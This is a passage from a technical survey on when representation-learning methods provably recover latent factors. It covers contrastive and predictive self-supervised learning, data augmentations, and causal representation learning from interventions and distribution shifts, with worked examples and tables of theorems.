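Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a likely reason. The von Mises–Fisher distribution moves all factors by similar amounts, whereas a heavy crop can change an object's apparent position completely and leave its species alone. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, therefore give each factor its own concentration $\lambda_i$:

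$$p(\tilde{s} \mid s) \propto e^{-(\tilde{s} - s)^\top \Lambda (\tilde{s} - s)}, \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n).$$

A high $\lambda_i$ means factor $i$ barely changes between views. The AnInfoNCE loss replaces the dot product with a weighted squared distance, whose weights $\hat{\Lambda}$ are learned along with the encoder.

Unequal concentrations leave less undetermined. Suppose the learned map is $h(s) = Qs$ with $Q$ orthogonal. For the learned distances to match the true ones,

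$$Q^\top \hat{\Lambda}\, Q = \Lambda.$$

Both matrices are diagonal, so the eigenvalue argument from linear ICA applies here too. $Q$ can mix two factors only if they have the same concentration. With concentrations of 25, 25 and 5, the learner may rotate the first two factors together but recovers the third by itself, up to sign. With three different values, it recovers all three individually. With three equal values, it recovers them only up to an arbitrary rotation.

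In this setting, ordinary InfoNCE can lose factors as well as leave the axes undetermined. In a simulation where five factors changed more than the other five, its representation lost the more variable factors almost completely, while AnInfoNCE recovered all ten. Rusak and colleagues then used a trained decoder to turn ten factors, with concentrations from 5 to 50, into images of digits. They measured an $R^2$ of 99.7% for AnInfoNCE and 77.4% for InfoNCE.

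The true factors behind real photographs are unknown, so the experiments on them measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect from the representation which augmentations an image had undergone. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, switching to AnInfoNCE raised this accuracy from 58% to 81%, where guessing gives 50%. But accuracy at classifying the objects fell from 90.9% to 88.4%, and on the larger ImageNet from 68.2% to 59.0%. A representation can evidently be good for classification because it discards factors, so high benchmark scores are poor evidence that a network has recovered all the factors behind the images.

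The new model doesn't fit real augmentations either. Rusak and colleagues encoded augmented digits with a separately trained network and found that a partner's factors could have a two-peaked distribution, which no choice of $\Lambda$ allows.

### What augmentations leave unchanged

If a factor never changes between views, its concentration is infinite. Pairs then carry no information about distances along that factor, and the argument for recovery up to a rotation fails. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows what can still be recovered. It divides the factors into content $c$, which both views share exactly, and style $v$, which may change. Content can influence style, and the factors within each group can depend on one another in any way.

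The mixing function must be smooth with a smooth inverse, and the density of the factors must be positive almost everywhere. Every style factor needs some chance of changing, though not necessarily alone, and its new values must cover a neighbourhood of some kind. The encoder has one output between 0 and 1 for each content factor and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(x) - r(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(r(x)),$$

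where $H$ is the entropy of the representation. InfoNCE approximates this kind of objective when there are many negatives, since they push representations apart. The theorem states that any smooth minimizer recovers the content as a block: $r(x)$ is an invertible function of $c$ and does not depend on $v$.

The proof starts with Darmois's construction, which is also used to show that nonlinear ICA is not identifiable without further assumptions. Here it turns the content factors into independent uniform variables. The resulting encoder gives both views the same output, so the first term is zero, and that output is uniform, so it has the highest entropy possible in this space. Since this encoder achieves the best value of both terms, every minimizer must also achieve both.

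A minimizer's output depends only on content. If it depended on style anywhere, then by smoothness it would do so throughout a small region, where augmentations change the style with positive probability. The two views would then sometimes have different outputs, which contradicts perfect alignment. The map from content to output must also be invertible, because it spreads the content evenly over a space with the same number of dimensions.

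This argument works even when the factors are dependent, but it doesn't separate the content factors from one another, because Darmois's construction can start from any of them and reach the same optimum. Two perfectly trained learners would therefore agree on the content up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear function.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem with five content and five style factors. The representation predicted content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every setting. It predicted style with an $R^2$ of 0.07 when all factors were independent, 0.37 when factors depended on one another only within each group, and 0.80 when style depended on content. Dependence on content should raise the score, since content then partly predicts style, but it can't explain the rise to 0.37, where style didn't depend on content.

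### The same image under different augmentations

In a simple example, a photograph of an animal has three factors: the animal's shape, its position in the frame and its hue. We treat a crop as a change of position and ignore its other effects.

| What the augmentations change | Content block | A permitted output |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Shape and position | (shape + position, shape − position) |
| Position | Shape and hue | (shape + hue³, hue) |
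| Position and hue | Shape | shape³ |

A model trained with only colour shifts as augmentation learns a representation with no information about hue, except what shape and position happen to predict. A model trained with only crops retains hue and discards position. The two models learn different factors even with the same photographs, unlimited data and perfect training, because the choice of augmentation defines what counts as content.

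To test this on images, von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a dataset with seven kinds of object and a causal graph over the factors (hares, for example, tend to match the colour of their surroundings). They trained encoders with eight outputs on image pairs made either by various augmentations or by changing the true factors before rendering. The table gives accuracy for object class (guessing yields 0.14) and $R^2$ for the other factors.

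| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| True hues changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
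| True positions changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Colour distortion removed hue and large crops removed position, as in the worked example. The encoder always retained the class when the true factors were changed directly, but mostly did not with a single image augmentation, even though both views share the same class. Under small crops, the encoder kept only the background hue, which is visible in almost any crop and is probably enough to identify the other view of the same image. The theorem, however, assumes an encoder that preserves all the content.

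A crop may also cut the object in half or leave it out, producing an image that the model cannot generate with any setting of position, hue and rotation. Colour distortion causes a similar problem, because distorted colours vary in about three ways, while the dataset's colours vary only in hue.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that combining crops with colour distortion isolates class as the only content. Their results don't quite support this, because object position could still be predicted with an $R^2$ of 0.69. The encoder had eight outputs, more than class needs, and in their simulations encoders stored style in spare outputs.

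Rusak and colleagues also compared their two losses on these images. With pairs made by changing the true factors, nonlinear predictions of the factors reached an $R^2$ of 0.94 with AnInfoNCE and 0.24 with InfoNCE, and both losses gave perfect classification. With pairs made by image augmentations, the $R^2$ was 0.65 with AnInfoNCE and 0.51 with InfoNCE, and AnInfoNCE's classification accuracy fell to 0.84. The loss and the images were the same in both tests, so AnInfoNCE's drop comes from the way augmentations generate pairs.

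### When the shared factors vary

If the division into content and style is fixed, the learner can identify the content only as a block. If different pairs share different factors, the overlaps between these shared sets can isolate single factors. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, consider pairs of images in which $k$ factors change and the rest stay the same. The learner knows $k$ but not which factors changed. For instance, one joint of a robot arm may move between two nearby video frames while the other joints stay still.

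Let $S$ and $S'$ be the sets of shared factors in two pairs. The factors are identifiable elementwise if, for every factor $i$, there is a positive probability that $S \cap S' = \{i\}$. If there are three factors and one changes at a time, the shared sets are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and each factor is the overlap of two of them. But if there are four factors and each pair changes either factors 1 and 2 or factors 3 and 4, the only shared sets are $\{3,4\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. No overlap then contains exactly one factor, so the condition fails. Unlike the content theorem, this result requires the factors to be independent.

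The practical version, Ada-GVAE, doesn't need $k$. It encodes both images, measures how far each coordinate's distribution differs between them, and treats coordinates below a threshold as shared. The threshold lies halfway between the smallest and the largest difference. For shared coordinates, it replaces both distributions with their average. Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five datasets and report that such pairs reliably led to disentangled representations, without labels for choosing among models. The method depends on some factors staying fixed, which rarely holds in natural video. (When the change between two images is an intervention on causally related factors, a different set of theorems applies.)

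Views can also come from different kinds of measurement. A photograph and its caption both depend on the object, but lighting affects only the photograph and the writer's phrasing affects only the caption. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) allow each modality its own mixing function and private factors. They prove that contrastive learning still recovers the shared factors as a block, even when factors depend on one another, and support this with simulations and a dataset of images with text.

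With more than two views, the overlaps between views can identify individual factors. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, let each view depend on only some of the factors, which may be causally related. For any subset of the views, contrastive learning recovers the information they all share, up to a smooth invertible function. Suppose three sensors record the factors $(s_1, s_2)$, $(s_2, s_3)$ and $(s_1, s_3)$. Each pair of sensors shares one factor, so all three factors can be recovered elementwise without assuming independence. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that one encoder per sensor is enough if the learner also selects which of the encoder's coordinates to compare with each of the other sensors.

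These results require the shared factors to match exactly across views, which fails if, for example, a caption writer sometimes calls an orange car red. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) points out this requirement and gives an identifiability guarantee for shared signals that vary randomly between views.

### Training without negatives

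Many recent methods use no negatives. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), for example, predicts the representation of one view from that of the other. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that, at zero prediction error, one can apply any invertible linear map to the representation $r$ and adjust the predictor $p$ to compensate. If the predictor is flexible enough, the same holds for any invertible function $m$, because replacing $r$ by $m \circ r$ and $p$ by $m \circ p \circ m^{-1}$ keeps the error at zero. The prediction task alone therefore identifies very little, and it also permits collapse.

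In 2025, Reizinger and colleagues still listed theory for non-contrastive methods as missing. Several results have appeared since, all restricting the distribution of the representation or of the prediction errors. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) covers canonical correlation analysis, which finds maximally correlated features of two views. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) shows that predictive models are identifiable if their prediction errors are Gaussian.

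The clearest case is LeJEPA, which pulls the representations of two views together while pushing their overall distribution towards a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume independent standard Gaussian factors and pairs of the form

$$\tilde{s} = \rho s + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is independent standard Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. If the representation is exactly Gaussian, the squared distance between views is smallest when the correlation between each output's two values is largest. Any output is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, in the form of Hermite polynomials. If these parts account for shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of its variance, the correlation is

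$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \leq \rho.$$

Equality requires $w_1 = 1$, so the best outputs are linear, and the Gaussian constraint makes the map orthogonal.

Paired views can exclude the swirl that makes the factors unidentifiable in nonlinear ICA, which the Gaussian constraint alone can't do. With $k = 0.1$, linear terms account for only 92% of each output's variance, and terms of third degree or higher account for the rest. At $\rho = 0.9$, the correlation between views is then at most 0.887, lower than the 0.9 that the true factors reach.

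This guarantee requires Gaussian factors, which make linear ICA fail. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero consider worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, and require the representation's outputs to be uncorrelated with unit variance. They prove that every optimal representation is linear if and only if the factors are Gaussian. They also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. With Gaussian pairs at $\rho = 0.99$, a linear function of the joint angles predicted the representation with an $R^2$ of 0.95. With pairs from the arm's actual movements, it explained at most half of the variance. Those movements violated several assumptions, so the drop can't be attributed to non-Gaussian angles alone.

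Joint angles also wrap around, which a Gaussian can't represent. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to factors on spheres and tori, and finds that the Gaussian is not special there. The target distribution has to suit the geometry of the factors, so a designer would need to know that geometry beforehand.

Even when the latent factors are Gaussian, LeJEPA recovers them only up to a rotation, which can mix factors that stay fixed between views with factors that change. *SplitJEPA* (2026) shows that sufficiently varied pairings resolve this ambiguity, and *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each factor separately without reconstructing the images. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses an agent's actions to recover individual factors and claims the first guarantee of doing so within the JEPA framework.

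## What do interventions and distribution shifts identify?

An agent's actions can reveal hidden factors, and so can deliberate experiments, such as silencing a gene or swapping a resistor. Each experimental condition, or environment, produces a dataset with its own distribution of the latent variables, while the mixing function stays the same. Causal representation learning uses these datasets to recover latent variables that influence one another, along with their causal graph.

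Looking for independent factors can give the wrong answer here. Suppose two latent variables follow

$$Z_1 = e_1, \qquad Z_2 = 2Z_1 + e_2,$$

with independent noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$. The observations are an unknown mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, but they are equally a mixture of $e_1$ and $e_2$. If the mixing is linear and the noise non-Gaussian, ICA will find the noise terms, and report $e_2 = Z_2 - 2Z_1$ where it should report $Z_2$. LiNGAM also starts by recovering noise terms, but its causal variables are measured, so it can work out how each noise term enters them. When the causal variables are latent, the data contain the causal equations and the mixing function only as one combined function. A single dataset doesn't show where one ends and the other begins. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*,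 call this the "spurious ICA solution". With nonlinear mixing, even the combined function is unidentifiable from a single dataset.

The causal graph is also harder to find when the variables are latent. One intervention is enough to determine which of two measured variables affects the other if they have no hidden common cause, but it isn't enough for two latent variables, because the learner can still redefine them.

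Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, however many interventions a learner sees, it can at best recover the variables elementwise and the graph up to relabelling. If the learner stretches each variable separately, every intervention on the original variables corresponds to an intervention on the same number of stretched variables that produces the same observations.

### What an intervention changes

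The density of causally related variables is a product with one factor, or mechanism, per variable:

$$p(z) = \prod_i p_i(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ denotes the parents of variable $i$. An intervention on $Z_k$ replaces $p_k$ with a new mechanism $\tilde{p}_k$ and leaves the other factors alone. If we compare the log density of the observations in this environment with that in the original one, the unchanged factors cancel. So does the Jacobian term, as it did in time-contrastive learning. This leaves

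$$\log p^{(k)}(x) - \log p^{(0)}(x) = \log \tilde{p}_k(z_k \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(k)}) - \log p_k(z_k \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(k)}).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the target of the intervention and its parents, so its gradient with respect to the latent variables is zero in every other coordinate. (Statisticians call the gradient of a log density its score, which is why some methods are called "score-based".) If a learner mixes the variables together, the difference between environments will generally depend on too many of the learner's coordinates to be a change in one mechanism.

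### A Gaussian example

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be standard Gaussians. Up to a constant, the log density of $Z$ is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z_1^2 + (z_2 - 2z_1)^2\right] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, z^\top \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} z.$$

The matrix is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The first of two interventions reduces the variance of $Z_1$ to $1/4$, and the second removes the effect of $Z_1$ on $Z_2$.

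| Intervention | New precision matrix | Change | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $Z_1$ reduced to 1/4 | $\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 |
| $Z_2$ cut off from $Z_1$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | 2 |

The learner sees only $x = GZ$, for some unknown invertible matrix $G$. Mixing turns a change $\Delta$ in the precision matrix of $Z$ into $G^{-\top}\Delta\,G^{-1}$, which has the same rank. If all interventions are perfect, a change of rank one means that the target has no parents.

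The change also shows how to unmix the source. Let $x_1 = Z_1 + Z_2$ and $x_2 = Z_2$. The first intervention changes the precision matrix of $x$ by

$$3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which corresponds to the quadratic form $3(x_1 - x_2)^2$. The learner concludes that the source is $x_1 - x_2$, up to scale, and this is indeed $Z_1$. In the second environment, $Z_2$ is independent of $Z_1$. The only weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ uncorrelated with $x_1 - x_2$ there is a multiple of $x_2$, so the learner finds $Z_2$ too. The two variables remain correlated when the intervention acts on $Z_1$ but not when it acts on $Z_2$, so the arrow runs from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$.

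Soft interventions break this reasoning. If an intervention changes only the noise in $Z_2$, reducing its variance to $1/4$, the precision matrix changes by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 12 & -6 \\ -6 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which also has rank one. The learner would mistake $Z_2 - 2Z_1$ for a source. With only noise interventions, it could fit every environment with $e_1$ and $e_2$ as the latent variables and no arrow between them, which is the spurious ICA solution again.

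An intervention that only weakens the arrow from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$ does not identify $Z_2$ either. Suppose it reduces the coefficient from 2 to 1, and a learner uses $W = Z_2 - Z_1$ in place of $Z_2$. Then $W = Z_1 + e_2$ before the intervention and $W = e_2$ after it, so a soft intervention on $Z_2$ looks the same as a perfect intervention on $W$. Learners that assume perfect interventions would all agree on $W$, even though the true variable is $Z_2$. Without that assumption, $Z_2 + aZ_1$ fits for almost any $a$, and the learner can establish only that $Z_1$ comes before the other variable.

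### Nonlinear mixing

In 2023, Squires and colleagues proved that one intervention per latent variable is both sufficient and necessary when the mixing and the causal equations are linear. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, kept linear equations with Gaussian noise but allowed any smooth, invertible mixing function. The precision matrix of the observations is then no longer useful, because nonlinear mixing destroys its linear structure. But the log density ratios are still quadratic functions of the latent variables. In the example they are, up to constants,

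$$-\tfrac{3}{2}Z_1^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2Z_1^2 - 2Z_1Z_2.$$

Two models that fit the data must agree on every such ratio at every observation. Buchholz and colleagues prove that their latent variables can then differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that each variable is the target of at least one intervention. The argument from precision matrices then shows that perfect interventions identify the variables up to order and scale, and the full graph up to relabelling. Soft interventions identify only which variables are ancestors of which, and only if none of them changes just the noise of a variable with parents.

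The learner has to know which dataset is the original, but not which variable each intervention targets. It also needs an intervention on every variable. In the example, without an intervention on $Z_2$, the learner could not distinguish $Z_2$ from $Z_2 + aZ_1$.

von Kügelgen and colleagues also drop the linear equations and the Gaussian noise. Their theorem for any number of variables requires two different perfect interventions on each one. The learner knows which two environments share a target but not what the target is. After a perfect intervention on $Z_k$, its mechanism no longer contains its parents, so the density ratio between the two environments is a function $r$ of $z_k$ alone. A second learner, with latent variables $\hat{z}$, explains the same ratio by a function $\hat{r}$ of one of its own coordinates:

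$$\hat{r}(\hat{z}_j) = r(z_k).$$

Differentiating with respect to any other coordinate $\hat{z}_l$ gives

$$0 = r'(z_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \hat{z}_l}.$$

If $r$ has a nonzero slope everywhere, $z_k$ can't depend on $\hat{z}_l$ or any other coordinate except $\hat{z}_j$. Repeating this argument for each pair of environments gives elementwise recovery. The graph follows from faithfulness, the assumption that influences along different paths never cancel exactly. If the second learner left out a true arrow, its graph would imply an independence that doesn't hold in the data.

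Shifting the mean of a Gaussian gives $r$ the required slope. For the iVAE, changes in the means alone couldn't rule out a rotation of Gaussian factors. But a rotation turns a shift in one variable into a shift in several, so assuming that each environment targets a single variable rules out solutions that would remain even with more environments of the general kind.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the original data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to identify two latent variables. A learner might attribute the interventions to the wrong variables, so they exclude this with a genericity condition, which requires that the old and new mechanisms not be fine-tuned to each other. Formally, some continuous function of $\tilde{p}_2(z_2)/p_2(z_2 \mid z_1)$ must have a different average in the original environment than after the intervention on $Z_1$. In the Gaussian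 example, the average logarithm of this ratio is −2 in the original environment and −0.5 when $Z_1$ has variance $1/4$, so the condition holds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one intervention per variable is also enough for larger systems, but they don't have a proof, which would need to exclude all $n! - 1$ wrong ways to match interventions to $n$ variables.

In tests on 50 simulated two-variable systems with linear Gaussian mechanisms and a neural network as the mixing function, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets fitted held-out data best in most cases. It was also the only one to recover the latent variables, with MCC values close to 1. The method fits a separate model for every combination of graph and targets. With five variables in a fixed causal order, there are 1,024 graphs and 120 ways to assign one intervention to each variable, which makes 122,880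 models.

Elementwise recovery leaves the scale of each variable arbitrary, so it can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention. It does preserve the strength of causal influences if we measure strength by information. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues' measure reduces to the mutual information between cause and effect. In the Gaussian example, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 5 \approx 0.80$, and a learner that returned $Z_1^3$ and $\sinh Z_2$ would get the same value.

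### Trading one assumption for another

Other theorems combine the assumptions differently. Ahuja and colleagues allow polynomial mixing and consider interventions that set a variable to a fixed value. Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues also allow polynomial mixing but need only soft interventions. Varici and colleagues developed the score-based approach for linear mixing and later extended it to general mixing.

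In 2022, Brehmer and colleagues used richer data, consisting of pairs of observations of the same system before and after an intervention. The noise terms outside the target keep their values, so only the target and its descendants can change. Such pairs are hard to collect. For example, a biologist who destroys a cell to measure its gene expression can't measure it again after an intervention.

The table is based largely on a comparison in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and omits technical conditions. "Ancestry" means the learner finds out which variables are ancestors of which, but not which influences are direct.

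| Result | Mixing | Latent model | Interventions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues, 2023 | Linear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Each variable, full graph |
| | Linear | Linear | One soft per variable | Variables mixed with their ancestors, ancestry |
| Ahuja and colleagues, 2023 | Polynomial | General | One per variable, setting it to a constant | Each variable, full graph |
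| Buchholz and colleagues | General | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per variable, plus original data | Each variable, full graph |
| | General | Linear Gaussian | One soft per variable, plus original data | Ancestry |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General | Two perfect per variable, pairing known | Each variable, full graph |
| Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues, 2023 | Polynomial | Nonlinear | Soft, on one variable at a time | Variables mixed with their ancestors, ancestry |
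| Varici and colleagues, 2023–24 | Linear | General | One perfect per variable | Each variable, full graph |
| | General | General | Two perfect per variable, pairing unknown | Each variable, full graph |
| Brehmer and colleagues, 2022 | General | General | Perfect, on each variable, with before-and-after pairs | Each variable, full graph |

Perfect interventions generally allow full recovery, while soft ones tend to leave a variable mixed with variables upstream of it. In one exception, Ahuja and colleagues recover each variable from soft interventions if the latent variables have bounded ranges.

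*Causal Component Analysis* studies how to recover the variables when the learner already knows the graph and the intervention targets. Even with this knowledge, one soft intervention per variable leaves each variable mixed with its ancestors. More soft interventions can reduce this to mixing with its parents, and one perfect intervention per variable gives elementwise recovery without the usual ambiguity about order. The paper also proves that full recovery requires as many interventions as there are variables, and a learner that doesn't know the graph needs at least that many.

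An intervention must also change the slope of the mechanism's log density with respect to the target almost everywhere. Otherwise, the interventions may not rule out the local swirls that flat densities allow.

When the graph has no arrows, the problem becomes nonlinear ICA. The elementwise theorem for auxiliary variables needs at least $2n+1$ conditions, which is 11 for five factors. If each intervention targets a single known variable, the original data and five interventions are enough for the same five factors.

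### Shifts without a known target

Outside the laboratory, environments often differ in many mechanisms at once. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask what a learner can recover if every mechanism may change between environments and the only restrictions on the mixing function and the causal equations are smoothness and invertibility.

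Their proof uses the Markov network of the latent variables. This network has a line between two variables if they remain dependent once all the others are known. For positive, smooth densities, there is no line exactly when

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(z)}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j} = 0.$$

If two coordinates $\hat{z}_k$ and $\hat{z}_l$ aren't connected in the learner's network, their cross-derivative is zero in every environment. As in the proof for auxiliary variables, the chain rule expresses this derivative in terms of the true variables, each of which contributes two unknowns. Here, each line in the true network contributes one more. With enough environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways, all these unknowns must be zero, which limits how the learner's coordinates can mix the true variables. A learner could avoid these constraints by connecting every pair of coordinates, so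 the method must also choose the network with the fewest lines.

Under faithfulness, this recovers the moral graph, which is the causal graph with an edge added between any two variables that share a child and the arrowheads removed. Each variable may stay mixed with its "intimate neighbours", the neighbours in the moral graph that are connected to all its other neighbours. In the chain $Z_1 \to Z_2 \to Z_3$, the learner recovers $Z_2$ by itself because its two neighbours aren't connected to each other. $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ may each stay mixed with $Z_2$, their only neighbour.

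Ng and colleagues recover the full graph by assuming that each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. They look for a sink, a variable without children. A sink appears in only one term of the log density, its own squared noise, so the second derivative with respect to it is constant within an environment. For example, let $Z_2 = Z_1^2 + e_2$, with standard Gaussian noise. Then

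$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_2^2} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_1^2} = -1 + 2z_2 - 6z_1^2.$$

The first is constant and the second isn't, so $Z_2$ is the sink. Its neighbours in the Markov network are its parents. The learner points these edges at the sink, removes it and repeats the search among the remaining variables. The proof needs third derivatives to vary enough between environments, which rules out causal equations that are linear everywhere.

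Some mixing remains because the environments may contain only soft changes. A variable can stay mixed with its "surrounding parents", the parents that are also parents of all its children. In the chain, $Z_3$ can stay mixed with $Z_2$ because replacing $Z_3$ with $Z_3 + aZ_2$ leaves the graph unchanged. But replacing $Z_2$ with $Z_2 + aZ_1$ would add an arrow, because $Z_3$ would then depend directly on $Z_1$. The table compares the two theorems and gives the minimum number of environments each requires.

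| True graph | Zhang and colleagues | Ng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_1 \to Z_2 \to Z_3$ | $Z_2$ alone; $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ each possibly mixed with $Z_2$; 9 environments | $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ alone; $Z_3$ possibly mixed with $Z_2$; 14 environments |
| $Z_1 \to Z_2 \leftarrow Z_3$ | All three possibly mixed; 10 environments | $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ alone; $Z_2$ possibly mixed with both; 18 environments |

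Jin and Syrgkanis had reached the same level of recovery in 2023 for single-variable interventions, assuming the learner knows which interventions share a target. The evidence for the more general theorem is so far limited to simulations with three latent variables. Plots of the estimates against the true values show a clear one-to-one relation for the first two variables and a blurred one for the third, as the theory predicts.

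### Interventions on groups of variables

Some interventions always act on the same few variables together, a common case between single-target interventions and unrestricted shifts. Suppose a drug alters two cellular processes, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and no available drug alters just one. Even if the drug removes all other influences on both, so that they become independent, a learner can always mix the two with a map that preserves their distribution under the drug, by the impossibility theorem for independent factors. The mixed variables may be dependent without the drug, but the learner can explain any dependence by adding an arrow between them in the causal graph.

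The learner can still treat the pair as a single variable with two coordinates. It then recovers a coarser causal model, or causal abstraction, whose arrows run between groups of variables. Biologists could use this model to predict the drug's effect on the rest of the cell, but not the effect of a new drug that acts on $Z_1$ alone. The grouping depends on which variables the available interventions can separate.

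Full recovery is sometimes possible even when an intervention acts on several variables at once. Different doses might change the variances of the two processes in the way they changed across the three segments of the time-contrastive example, where those changes were enough to separate two Gaussian factors. For linear mixing, Ng and colleagues list two theorems from 2024 showing that perfect interventions on several variables can recover every variable and the full graph, if the interventions are varied enough.

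### Invariance and exchangeability

Many of these theorems have similar proofs, which suggests a common principle. In their work on the invariance principle, Yao, Rancati and colleagues argue that most of these methods align the representation with something that stays the same across parts of the data. This can be the values of some variables, as in before-and-after pairs, or a distribution, such as that of $Z_1$ when an intervention acts on $Z_2$. A learner that isolates whatever has the required invariance can recover those variables as a block, and overlaps between blocks can separate the variables further, as they did with augmented photographs.

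On this account, a learner can identify the variables without causal assumptions, since a symmetry unrelated to interventions can work just as well. The learner makes causal assumptions when it draws arrows between the variables and interprets differences between datasets as interventions. Two learners may therefore agree on the variables for reasons unrelated to how those variables affect one another.

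Reizinger and others proposed another common framework in 2025, based on exchangeable data. Observations are exchangeable if their order doesn't matter, though they may still depend on one another. Suppose many weather stations each record temperature $X$ and resistance $Y$ on two days. The mean temperature varies between stations, but the law $Y = X + e$ is the same everywhere. Two readings from one station are dependent because both reflect that station's mean.

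This dependence reveals the causal direction even if everything is Gaussian. Once we know the first day's temperature, the first day's resistance doesn't help predict the second day's temperature, because resistance differs from temperature only by noise. But once we know the first day's resistance, the first day's temperature still helps predict the second day's resistance. If the station means, the daily variation and the noise all have variance 1, the covariance between these last two, given the first day's resistance, is $1/3$. It would be zero in a model with the arrow reversed and with causes and mechanisms that vary independently between stations.

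Time-contrastive learning fits the same framework, with time segments in place of stations and changing variances in place of changing means. In this framework, causal discovery and nonlinear ICA both depend on variation between groups of observations, either in the causes or in the mechanisms. The argument requires causes and mechanisms to vary independently, so it fails if, for example, engineers install different resistors in hot places.

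### Intervening on an unknown variable

All the theorems that guarantee full recovery from one or two interventions per variable assume that each intervention targets only one variable. Critics call this unrealistic, because experimenters can hardly act on exactly one latent variable before anyone has found the latent variables.

One reply is that nobody has to know the target. A gene-editing experiment may affect a single process even if the biologist can't say which. But the experiment must still have only one target. Some results for "unknown targets" also assume more knowledge than the phrase suggests. Ng and colleagues prove that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues for larger systems assumes this knowledge. They reply that the targets remain unknown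 relative to the causal order, and that pairs of environments with the same target arise naturally when experimenters run the same setup with different parameters. The later result by Varici and colleagues doesn't need the pairing.

Another reply is to drop the assumption of single targets and use general shifts, but this requires far more environments. For ten latent variables in a chain, the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires at least 56 environments, and if every variable affects all later ones, it requires 284. Two perfect interventions per variable would require only 20. Some researchers expect natural shifts to affect only a few mechanisms at a time, which would make single targets more plausible, but this is an empirical hypothesis that the theorems don't establish. Whether the theorems' guarantees hold with few environments and finite samples is a separate problem.

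A poor fit between model and data can sometimes reveal a false assumption about targets, but not always, as the example with $W = Z_2 - Z_1$ showed for the related assumption that interventions are perfect.

Whether an intervention has one target also depends on how one describes the system. Suppose two rooms have independent Gaussian temperatures with equal variances. One laboratory has a separate heater for each room. Another has a boiler that warms both rooms equally and a pump that moves heat from one to the other. Each heater changes one temperature, while the boiler changes only the sum of the temperatures and the pump changes only their difference. The sum and difference are also independent, so both laboratories satisfy the assumptions. They can recover different variables from the same sensors because they have different tools.

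## Can assumptions about the mixing function replace extra data?

A learner with one unlabelled dataset has no environments to compare, but restricting the mixing function may still make the factors identifiable. The restriction helps if it allows the true $f$ but excludes $f \circ m^{-1}$ for every function $m$ that mixes factors.

### Factors that affect few measurements

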